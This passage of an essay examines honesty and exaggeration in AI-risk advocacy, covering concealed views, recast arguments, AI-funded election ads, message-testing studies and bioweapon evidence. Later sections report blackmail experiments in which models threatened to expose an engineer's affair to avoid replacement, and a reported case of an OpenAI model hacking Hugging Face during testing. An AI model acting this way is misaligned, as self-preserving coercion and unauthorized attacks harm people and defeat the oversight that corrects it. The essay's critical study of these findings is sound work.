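Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, thinks the fear behind this silence is mostly mistaken. He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who treats extinction as a serious and widely shared concern is more likely to get a serious hearing than someone who mentions it as if it were embarrassing.

Soares's best story is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

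Soares also cites the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. People they had a slight personal connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, nearly always responded well. Cold emails to celebrities mostly failed, and most elected officials declined to comment, although some praised the book in private.

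A LessWrong moderator who promoted the essay found this only moderately convincing, since the two had presumably worked hard to get strong endorsements and had not sampled readers at random. The officials' behavior is also mixed evidence. Their private praise suggests that blunt talk persuades some of them, but their refusal to repeat it in public suggests they still expect that doing so would hurt them. Soares's evidence is one dinner and a set of endorsements, and OliviaJ's is one secondhand story about an office. Neither side has the proper research the moderator wanted on which ways of talking about AI risk work with which audiences.

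Soares, who had advised making SB 1047 explicit about extinction, disagrees with his friend about what the bill showed. He thinks politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance took AI regulation for ordinary red tape that would hold back American companies or protect the largest ones. In his view, a bill asking for annual safety reports encouraged that reading, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for so little, and people can tell when something is suspicious. He concedes that the veto fit both his theory and his friend's. The friend was later surprised by the book's endorsements, but pointed out that courage working in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023. Someone who helped write a government report on AI agreed, recalling fierce resistance in 2023 to printing the word "extinction".

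Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research, doubted that the drafters were hiding anything. He said the people he knew who worked on SB 1047 were happy to call it ridiculous that AI companies faced no constraints that might reduce extreme risks. Soares answered that even this sentence was timid. He argued that someone who talks about helping to "mitigate extreme risks" can treat those risks as tiny one day and large the next, and that saying it in conversation is different from writing it into a bill. Shlegeris also thought a tougher bill would have made more enemies, and couldn't see whom it would have won over. Soares recalled saying at the time that an explicit bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public debate, though he acknowledged that hindsight might have affected his memory.

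They also disagree about why officials have become more receptive. Shlegeris attributes the change almost entirely to AI progress. Soares says that congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in summer 2023, and that blunt advocates have caused much of the change since. They are partly describing different people. Shlegeris knows drafters who speak plainly, while Soares has sat in meetings where he thought most people didn't.

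Other people sound cautious because their views are cautious. One commenter who put the risk closer to 25% said he couldn't honestly announce that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because a badly managed halt could make things worse. He compared this to Iranian leftists demanding an end to the Shah's regime and getting something they had not wanted. Another commenter replied that people with this view often tell outsiders that stopping is naive, without adding that they would stop if it could be done well. The first commenter agreed that he had sometimes made this mistake and said he was trying to add that more often.

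Soares objects when someone who thinks the danger is large says that it deserves attention "even if" the chance is very small, though he does not ask everyone to predict doom. By the definitions used here, such a statement is misleading but not a lie, since listeners will assume the speaker thinks the chance is small.

### After company staff spoke openly

By September 2026, people inside the companies were saying some of what Leahy and Alfour had wanted to hear. Hubinger, for example, had published his estimate under his own name. An adviser who fears that a legislator will find extinction outlandish can now cite him. That weakens the argument about credibility, but the explanation still takes as long, and advisers still have to decide whether a particular bill should mention extinction.

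The dispute has shifted toward how prominently people say these things. Earlier in 2026 Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at Soares's institute, accused Anthropic of a "candor gap". Defenders, including the blogger Scott Alexander, pointed out that Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Bensinger replied that Amodei gave this figure when an interviewer asked for it, and that few outsiders know what it means. He proposes judging a company by its average statement, weighted by how visible it tries to make each one. By that measure, he thinks, Anthropic presents itself as a normal company with everything under control. He also quotes Amodei telling lawmakers that the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" makes them hard to address directly, and calls this indefensible from someone who expects such powerful AI so soon.

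Alexander answered that Amodei doesn't sound like Bensinger because Amodei sincerely believes something different. Bensinger says he never asked Anthropic to call the situation hopeless, and that a company can hope to succeed while warning loudly that it might not. His reply is fair, but his charge rests on examples he picked, and nobody has measured how typical they are. Coxon's complaint that executives soften their fears for the press supports the charge, but it is also one person's account.

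Another exchange shows how badly people can misjudge what someone believes. In a short review of *If Anyone Builds It*, the philosopher William MacAskill called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger thought this might be a polite way of saying one in ten thousand. Shlegeris, who knows MacAskill, told him that the figure was perhaps 5% and that MacAskill found the situation pretty scary. Bensinger accepted the correction but thought MacAskill had been cagey. Shlegeris disagreed, and MacAskill had not confirmed either description. A number in the review would have left them much less to argue about.

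### Where the two sides come closest

Leahy and Alfour want people to volunteer their beliefs on grave matters. OliviaJ wants people to be free to keep them private, and Shlegeris says only that anyone asked about AI doom should state their concerns plainly. Habryka excuses people who skip a long explanation, but not those who get friends to help hide a connection. All of them could accept something close to OliviaJ's rule for ties to effective altruism, which is to answer truthfully if asked and not ask others to conceal them, though Leahy and Alfour would consider this a bare minimum.

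The main excuse for staying silent about a belief or affiliation is that bringing it up takes too long. That excuse fails when someone asks directly, because they have chosen to spend time on the subject.

Asking others to conceal does a different kind of harm from staying quiet oneself. An adviser who keeps quiet about her own views leaves her colleagues free to state theirs, and the legislator can learn from them. If she asks them to cover for her, she deprives the legislator of those other sources and makes an honest colleague look disloyal. Habryka and OliviaJ would still allow such requests from people in real danger, and a promise to protect a friend's confidence is a separate case.

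Under this rule, the adviser may spend her half hour on reporting requirements. If the legislator asks what worries her most, she says human extinction, which she thinks is about 20% likely. If he asks whether reporting would be enough, she says that she would rather see development stop, and that reporting requirements are the most she thinks he can pass. She can call the proposal an improvement but not a solution.

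But a legislator who thinks of AI as a chatbot won't know to ask about extinction. Soares suggests raising it politely by stating one's best understanding of the danger, saying that the listener needn't agree, offering to explain the reasons another time, and then working together where interests overlap. Saying this takes about twenty seconds and lets the legislator know what to ask. The legislator could still respect the adviser less afterward, and nobody has measured how much less.

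## Making the case through national security and present harms

An adviser with half an hour has to choose which reasons to give as well as which beliefs to mention. Recasting means arguing for a policy on grounds other than the advocate's main reasons. For example, an adviser is recasting if she argues for a law on security at AI companies by talking only about Chinese spies, when her own fear is that people will lose control of AI.

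Recasting works because people can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reason for it. On a committee of nine, four members might worry about China, three about hackers and two about human extinction. No single argument would win a majority, but all nine might vote for the security law if each hears the reason that matters to them, and nobody has to say anything false to make those arguments.

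An advocate can also recast dishonestly. Three questions help to tell the difference:

1. Does she believe the argument she is making?
2. Would the policy still make sense if that argument were the only true one?
3. Would she admit her main motive if someone asked?

If the advocate doesn't believe that China wants the software, she is lying. If she does believe it, and the risk of theft is reason enough for the law, the legislator loses little by not hearing about extinction, because he would be right to vote for the law even if she is wrong about that. If the risk of theft is real but doesn't justify the law, he may vote for something he wouldn't want if he understood it. And if she would deny her main motive when asked, he has no good way to find any of this out.

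An argument that wins support for a bill may not justify every part of it. Suppose an adviser promotes a security law to a legislator by talking only about China. The law also makes companies test whether their models resist shutdown, and an industry lobbyist offers to drop his opposition if that part is removed. The legislator will probably take the deal, since the test does nothing to stop spies. The adviser then loses the part of the law she cares about most, because she never gave the legislator a reason to defend it.

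### Rivals, weapons and hackers

Rivalry with China is a good reason to protect AI software from theft and restrict exports of advanced chips, but not to slow American companies down. If the only danger were losing to China, an American pause would increase it. An adviser who wants AI development to stop can't honestly use the rivalry as her argument unless she proposes that both countries stop.

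The danger of bioweapons is a reason to test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen and to keep it from doing so, but not a reason to worry about a model that refuses every question about biology and deceives its makers. Arguing from this danger also tempts advocates to exaggerate by claiming more than the evidence supports, whatever their motive.

Cyberattack is the risk closest to the adviser's own fear, loss of control. In July 2026, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face during testing, an example of an AI system attacking a company on its own initiative. With a legislator who worries about hacking, she can use this case to discuss loss of control as part of a conversation about cybersecurity.

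Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a security argument openly in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Their central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which they compare to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking its data centers. Expecting this gives each country a reason not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers. They also want states to keep weaponizable AI away from rogue actors and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

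Their argument does well on the three questions. Nothing suggests they disbelieve it. Deterrence would make sense even to a reader who thinks AI will always obey its owners, because that reader would still fear a rival who owned it. Hendrycks's worry about extinction is also public, since in 2023 his center published a one-sentence statement calling it a global priority to reduce that risk.

Even an honest national security argument can encourage faster AI development, which is a serious objection to using it. A legislator who accepts that AI will decide the balance of power between the United States and China may conclude that America should guard its software. He may also conclude that it should build AI faster, and companies that want fewer rules will encourage him to. Hendrycks and colleagues make the second conclusion easier to reach by recommending competitiveness, which a reader can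 adopt while ignoring their other recommendations. OliviaJ's worry that officials would speed up AI once they understood its power applies here too.

One reply is that deterrence slows everybody down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race to build artificial general intelligence but counts deterrence, along with cooperation, among the promising alternatives. Countries in a race try to slow their rivals while speeding up themselves, whereas mutual deterrence slows both sides and so prevents the race and its harms. The paper warns that sabotage could escalate into a military conflict. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper also doubts that deterrence could halt progress permanently.

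This is a better defense of MAIM than of talking about rivalry. A legislator who hears a thirty-second version will remember China and may forget the mutual slowdown. The adviser can reduce that risk by telling him her main motive. If she says that she wants the software locked up, and that a race would frighten her even if America won it, he can hardly mistake her for an ally in speeding up AI development. She can't say this if she is hiding her fear of AI itself.

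### Children, jobs and data centers

A law that stops companies from offering romantic chatbots to children makes sense even if harm to children is the only danger, but it would do almost nothing about a superintelligent system. A rule that requires testing the largest models for signs of deception is relevant to extinction, but parents' worries about chatbots don't justify it, so the adviser would mislead people if she used child safety to argue for it. Child safety therefore tends to be an honest argument only for the laws she cares less about.

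Some measures avoid the problem because they would help with both harmful chatbots and dangerous research models. Examples are rules that require companies to report serious accidents, allow outside inspections and protect employees who raise concerns. She could defend those rules to a worried parent without exaggerating.

The argument about jobs is harder to use honestly. A safety advocate might say that companies should release new models more slowly because the models will put people out of work. If unemployment were the only danger, other remedies might work better, such as taxing the companies and paying the people who lose their jobs. A legislator who offers her one of those has answered her argument without addressing what she fears. If she then raises a new objection, he may reasonably wonder whether jobs were ever her real concern.

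The same can happen with data centers, which AI companies need to train and run their models. According to Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, 71% of Americans told Gallup they would oppose one in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. They most often mentioned water, energy, land, noise, air pollution and the lack of community consent. Someone who wants to slow AI down may welcome these protests for a different reason. In Uruguay, campaigners went to court in 2022 to discover Google's plans and learned that a proposed center would use two million gallons of drinking water a day. Google eventually built a smaller one that didn't use water for cooling. People who had worried about the water got much of what they wanted, but a campaigner who had joined them to slow down AI would have needed another objection.

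### Election ads that left out AI

In the 2026 American elections, groups with AI money spent heavily on ads about other subjects. Two rival networks of super PACs did most of the spending in congressional races. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants a single national framework for AI instead of separate state rules. Its large donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. The other, Public First, wants more regulation and has received at least $20 million from Anthropic.

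Early in the year, NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* reported that neither network's ads for the first primaries mentioned AI. The Public First network spent more than $1.6 million backing Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman in North Carolina, with an ad that praised her for opposing immigration raids and holding Donald Trump accountable. The ad did not mention a proposed data center that had become an issue in her race. Leading the Future's Republican arm paid for biographical ads, at $500,000 each, for candidates in North Carolina and Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted at least seven congressional candidates in Texas who had received more than $2.8 million in total from such groups, with names like Defending Our Values PAC.

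The fiercest contest was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who supports AI safety laws and was running for Congress. Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, spent more than $1.5 million attacking him, partly for his time at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration enforcement agency. Bores says he quit over that work. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, has supported Leading the Future. The Public First side answered with an ad about right-wing billionaires trying to buy the seat.

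One early ad against Bores did address AI policy, warning of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). By late June, groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $15 million on the race, which seemed mainly to have made Bores better known. Nationally, CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found that the two largest AI committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 congressional candidates by the end of June.

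The ads asked people to vote for or against a candidate, and Foushee's record on immigration may have been a good reason to vote for her. But it was not a reason to support Public First's goals, and a voter who liked her record on immigration but opposed AI regulation might have voted differently if he had known why the ad existed. The Palantir ad is more troubling because it held the company against Bores while Leading the Future, the group behind the ad, was taking support from one of the company's founders. The group's stated concern is AI policy, so Palantir was evidently not why it opposed him.

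Both networks explained themselves when a reporter asked. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helps lead Public First, told NBC "we know AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind" and argued that worries about the cost of living and corruption are inseparable from AI. Jesse Hunt of Leading the Future said the group looks for the candidates it considers most pro-innovation on AI. But a voter who saw an ad from the Jobs and Democracy PAC would first have had to find out who was behind it. Colorado Politics' *AI is already reshaping US politics at every level* (2026) describes another group, the Innovation Council, which intended to spend up to $100 million defending Trump's AI agenda. It doesn't have to disclose its donors, so nobody can ask the anonymous ones about their main motive.

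Campaigns have long worked this way. NBC News mentions groups concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency and the environment that win elections on whatever subject voters care about, then press their own cause with the winners. The practice is common, but that excuses the concealment only if voters know about it, and bland group names make that less likely.

Public First Action, a nonprofit in the same network as Public First, stayed closer to its own subject when it backed Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee on child safety. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment she led, which dropped a proposed ban on state AI laws. She had argued partly that states had to be free to protect children. Voters who agree with her about that get a politician willing to regulate AI companies, even if she never thinks about extinction.

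### Which arguments move the public

Advocates who lead with present harms can cite *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which argues that extinction is a bad subject for mobilizing people. Reminders of death make people defensive. Most people underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly improving AI seem unrealistic. People also engage more readily with things that relate to their own lives, which a takeover by machines does not.

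Their evidence includes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). When people named important problems unprompted, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presents the same survey and identifies five groups it considers closest to taking civic action. In a separate message test with 1,063 people, warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize, and warnings about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

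Trippenbach and colleagues propose using these everyday concerns to build public pressure, then using that pressure to win "structural measures" against AI risks in general. They published this strategy of recasting, so they would evidently admit to it if asked, but parents who see the resulting ads are unlikely to have read the paper. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that run campaigns, which gives them an interest in concluding that what the cause lacks is the right message.

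They raise a good counterexample to their own theory. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion even though no such war had happened. They answer that viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered cities burning in the Second World War. If that is right, extinction warnings may become more effective as AI systems do frightening things that people can picture. The survey and the message test were both done before the Hugging Face hack.

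Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults in a randomized trial in March 2026. On its index of how well each argument mobilized people, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation that was part of the trial. The group wrote in Truthout that anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety was.

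The top argument scored exactly 100, which suggests that the index compares the arguments with one another, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that it moved 14% of the people who read about it. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where researchers seek grants, the group had also warned that messages that work in controlled settings may fail in real campaigns.

Extinction came last in both tests, but the top argument differed. Jobs did very well in Trippenbach and colleagues' test and only moderately in Social Change Lab's. A separate randomized experiment by Abel Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, provides some evidence for the environmental argument. Negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them.

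Campaigners on present harms have had the opposite worry, that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The passages were real news stories that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

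The extinction stories made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. Concern about present harms stayed higher than concern about extinction. The clearest sign that the stories distracted people from present harms was in the second study, where those who had read about extinction rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and there was no drop in the larger third study.

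The correction for multiple testing matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this finding concerns individuals and leaves open whether such talk shifts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

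Hoes and Gilardi's result makes it hard for an advocate who gives a speech about jobs to justify leaving out extinction on the ground that people can worry about only one thing. The result doesn't show whether mentioning both would mobilize as many people as mentioning jobs alone. The researchers asked some participants to sign a petition, but the results they present are about how capable people thought AI was and how likely and serious they thought the harms were.

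Blunt warnings can also recruit people who are too few to show up in an average. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face hack, then reached 681 in the week when Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. If such a warning moved one person in ten thousand to volunteer, a trial with 3,467 participants would probably include none of them, but a warning that reached ten million people would produce a thousand volunteers. PauseAI was also organizing protests in three cities the week Coxon resigned, and the resignation was dramatic news in itself, so the warning can't account for all the sign-ups.

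Public opinion may also have moved since these studies. The pollster Public First, which is unconnected with the super PAC of the same name, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. Seismic's survey covered different countries and asked a different question, so comparing the two doesn't show a trend.

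### Frank briefings in Parliament

All these experiments tested members of the public. Lawmakers may react differently, because they have staff, can ask questions, and are expected to think about unlikely disasters as part of their job. ControlAI, a British campaign group, briefs parliamentarians frankly about the risk of extinction. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports the group's claim that more than 100 of them, from several parties, support its calls for stronger safeguards on advanced AI. PauseAI's British branch has taken a similar route. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes how the group sent a memo to every member of the House of Commons before a debate and drafted some of the speeches.

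ControlAI's hundred supporters are the best evidence against the belief that it's impossible to discuss extinction with politicians. They make up about 7% of the roughly 1,400 members of the two houses, which is a lot for a group that has had about three full-time staff. But the figure is ControlAI's own, and it doesn't show how many members heard the briefing and declined. Signing a statement is also much easier than voting against one's party. Nobody has randomly assigned lawmakers to hear about extinction or about child safety, so ControlAI could have won two hundred supporters, or fifty, if it had led with something else.

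The messenger may matter as much as the subject. The research firm Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an earlier round of tests in which participants read that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

### Whether the support lasts

Participants in the Engagious tests backed six policies, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and tighter export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An adviser can apparently leave extinction out and still win support, but a person who backs a kill switch without fearing a catastrophe may not fight hard for it when a company complains about the cost.

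None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether support won on one ground carries over to another, but a few cases are suggestive. In 2021, for example, the operator of Ireland's electricity grid stopped connecting new data centers around Dublin because it feared blackouts. Organizers had been campaigning for parliament to impose a moratorium. They got much the same result without a vote, so they had no political victory to defend when the pause lapsed in December 2025.

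Support has also broadened from one harm to others. After fourteen-year-old Molly Russell took her own life, her father's campaign about the material Instagram had shown her helped produce Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. The act covers much more than suicide content, and ministers have kept adding to it, but its other targets are also online harms. A parent who cares about one of these harms will easily see why the others matter, whereas nobody has shown that a campaign about chatbots and children leads people to care about superintelligence.

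Advocates can avoid depending on that transfer by stating their different reasons from the start. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes a march of about 300 people past the London offices of AI companies in February 2026, which PauseAI organized with a newer group called Pull the Plug. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organization, told the marchers, "We do not agree on everything," and listed safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art and human dignity among their concerns. They shared the wish to slow AI development.

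Even this openness was incomplete, because Pull the Plug's organizers say that an anonymous person who works in the AI industry backs it. Still, the marchers knew why the people beside them had come. Someone who joined to protect her job, and goes home once her union wins that protection, will have no reason to think that PauseAI used her.

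## Overstating the danger of AI

Advocates can give their honest reasons for a policy and still exaggerate them. A speaker exaggerates when she leads her audience to believe something stronger than she believes herself, or stronger than the evidence supports. The adviser who thinks the chance is 20% but tells the legislator 60% exaggerates her own belief. If she says 20% but adds that research has established the figure, she reports her belief accurately but exaggerates the evidence, because nobody knows how to measure that chance.

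Someone who sincerely states an extreme view is neither exaggerating nor concealing their view. Yudkowsky, whose p(doom) is above 95%, is not exaggerating when he states that figure, but he would be if he implied that most AI researchers shared it. Critics often overlook this distinction and treat an extreme claim as a sign of bad faith.

### How a warning grows

Speakers can exaggerate the danger of AI by quoting a real estimate selectively. According to Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. A placard that said "up to 50%" would quote Hinton correctly but omit the lower end of his range. Alexander himself quotes Christiano's "50/50 chance of doom" without adding that Christiano put the chance of extinction at only about 20%.

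People also drop caveats when they repeat someone else's claim. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained on a podcast about pronouncements that "50% of white collar jobs" would go, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). More than a year later, the reporter Ma (2026) also left out "entry-level" in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. Both versions cover more jobs than Amodei's claim did.

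Word choice can also exaggerate the danger. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two longtime critics of environmental alarmism, objects to talk of AI "civilizations", preferences and desires. They think such language makes a software failure sound like a rebellion and lets skeptics dismiss real dangers. They point out that a program without desires can still do terrible damage if criminals or governments use it.

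People also exaggerate research by citing a weak study as proof or by describing behavior in a staged test as though it were spontaneous, and AI safety has a much-discussed case of each.

### Schneider's double bind

Climate scientists had earlier faced the temptation to exaggerate. In October 1989 *Discover* magazine quoted one of them, Stephen Schneider, on what he called a "double ethical bind". As scientists, he said, he and his colleagues had promised to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat. But they were also human beings who wanted to reduce the risk of a disastrous change in the climate. For that they needed broad public support, which meant getting a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", he said, and make simplified, dramatic statements that hardly mention any doubts. He thought no formula could solve the problem and that each scientist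 had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

Critics have often quoted the passage without its last sentence. *The Detroit News* did so in an editorial that year, and Schneider wrote to the paper to object. In the full passage, he describes a pressure on scientists and hopes they can resist it, but the shortened version sounds like advice to mislead people.

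The full passage is still uncomfortable, because a balance between being effective and being honest implies giving up some of one for the other. Schneider never explains how a scientist who hardly mentions her doubts could be fully honest. He later suggested using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and backing up short statements with detailed articles and books. The articles and books help the people who read them, but most of the audience will hear only the short statement.

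So the short statement has to include the doubt. Probabilities make this easier than Schneider's account suggests. "I think there's a one in five chance that this kills everyone" is alarming, takes a few seconds to say and makes clear that the speaker thinks it probably won't happen.

### Chatbots and bioweapons

In 2023 several policy researchers argued that companies should stop releasing their most capable models openly. Anyone can download an open model, so its developer can't withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. One of the main fears was that open models would help people make biological weapons.

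The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), in *Propaganda or Science*, checked every citation for this claim in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and concluded that none was good evidence. Most led back to one classroom exercise at MIT, in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemic pathogens. The chatbots answered, but no comparison group used a search engine, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added. 1a3orn thought the best evidence was Anthropic's account of its own tests, which outsiders could not examine. A reader who saw the long list of references would have thought many studies supported the claim.

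1a3orn also complained that a single funder, Open Philanthropy, had paid for almost all the weak papers. The lack of a control group would have been just as serious with a different funder.

In early 2024, OpenAI and the research organization RAND each ran a better study, comparing how well people planned a biological attack on paper with and without a language model. Neither found that the model gave a statistically significant advantage. In OpenAI's study of 100 people, the biology experts who used the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, but the difference could have been due to chance.

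*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work rather than with planning on paper. In the summer of 2025, the study randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or only the internet. The participants tried a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

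Claiming that AI gives novices no help would exaggerate in the other direction. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Because so few people finished the core sequence, the trial could have missed a large effect on completion. Even if ten people with AI had finished, twice as many as without it, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

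The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which companies have since replaced. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The claim of uplift doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, who studied novices. But outsiders still can't fully check a company's judgments of its own product, a problem 1a3orn complained about in 2023.

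Mythos 5 is not an open model, but Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that open models trail the leading American ones by just over four months. The policy researchers of 2023 overstated their evidence, but their forecast may still turn out to be right. The adviser can honestly tell a legislator that companies now report a danger from skilled teams, and that the best published trial found no significant gain for beginners using older models.

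### The blackmail experiments

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Researchers gave it access to invented emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, even when the emails implied that the new system shared its values.

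A month later, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, extended the test to 16 models from several companies. In one version, where the company planned to wipe the assistant that afternoon, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

Anthropic was open about how artificial the test was. Its researchers had deliberately left the model little choice but to resort to blackmail or accept being replaced, and they reported that with more options Opus 4 strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. They had seen no blackmail in real use. Even so, TechCrunch's headline in May was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The article explained the setup, but someone who read only the headline would think the model had threatened real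 engineers.

The percentages are also easy to misread as the chance that a model will blackmail someone in ordinary use. That chance is the probability that the model meets a situation like this one, multiplied by the probability that it then blackmails someone. The experiments measured only the second probability, in a situation that researchers had designed to produce the behavior. If such a situation came up once in ten million uses, a 96% rate would mean about one blackmail attempt in ten million uses.

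*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticized the wider body of research on AI "scheming", to which these experiments belong. Several of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The paper compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" at the sight of a swan, observers thought she had coined a name for it. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that he was mostly imitating his teachers. The paper argues that researchers on scheming are making similar mistakes, because they rely on striking anecdotes, often lack control conditions, and have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. It also criticizes them for describing models in words suited to human minds, such as "pretend".

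Lynch and colleagues avoided some of these faults. They counted outcomes over many runs, and blackmail almost disappeared when they removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict with the model's assigned goal. It is harder to tell whether a model was just continuing a story. Models learn from a great deal of fiction, where details like an affair and a shutdown in the same inbox usually matter to the plot. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. This is evidence that the model was not only playing along, but what a model writes about its situation may not show what drives its behavior.

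Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares most of the worrying AI security incidents to testing cars without seatbelts or airbags and then concluding from the damaged dummies that cars are inherently unsafe. This is a fair criticism of some reporting, but engineers do learn from tests with parts removed, and people can remove the safeguards from an open model. The comparison also doesn't fit every part of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had staged the evaluation, but the agents went on to attack a company that had no part in it. It is therefore an exaggeration for advocates to call the whole episode spontaneous or for skeptics to call it only a test.

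### The charge that warnings are marketing

A common and simpler explanation for alarming claims is that fear is good for business. On the podcast in May 2025, Sacks accused Amodei of repeatedly presenting "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern", and gave Anthropic's bioweapon warnings as an example. He agreed that people should worry about losing control of AI, but thought the companies had hyped the danger beyond any evidence, and suspected an agenda. By October he was accusing Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by frightening the government into adopting rules that would shut out its competitors.

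Sacks charged that the warnings go beyond the evidence and that there is an agenda behind them. The first charge is about accuracy and the second is about sincerity. Either could be true without the other, since a warning can be accurate even if the company giving it profits from it, and a sincere person can be wrong.

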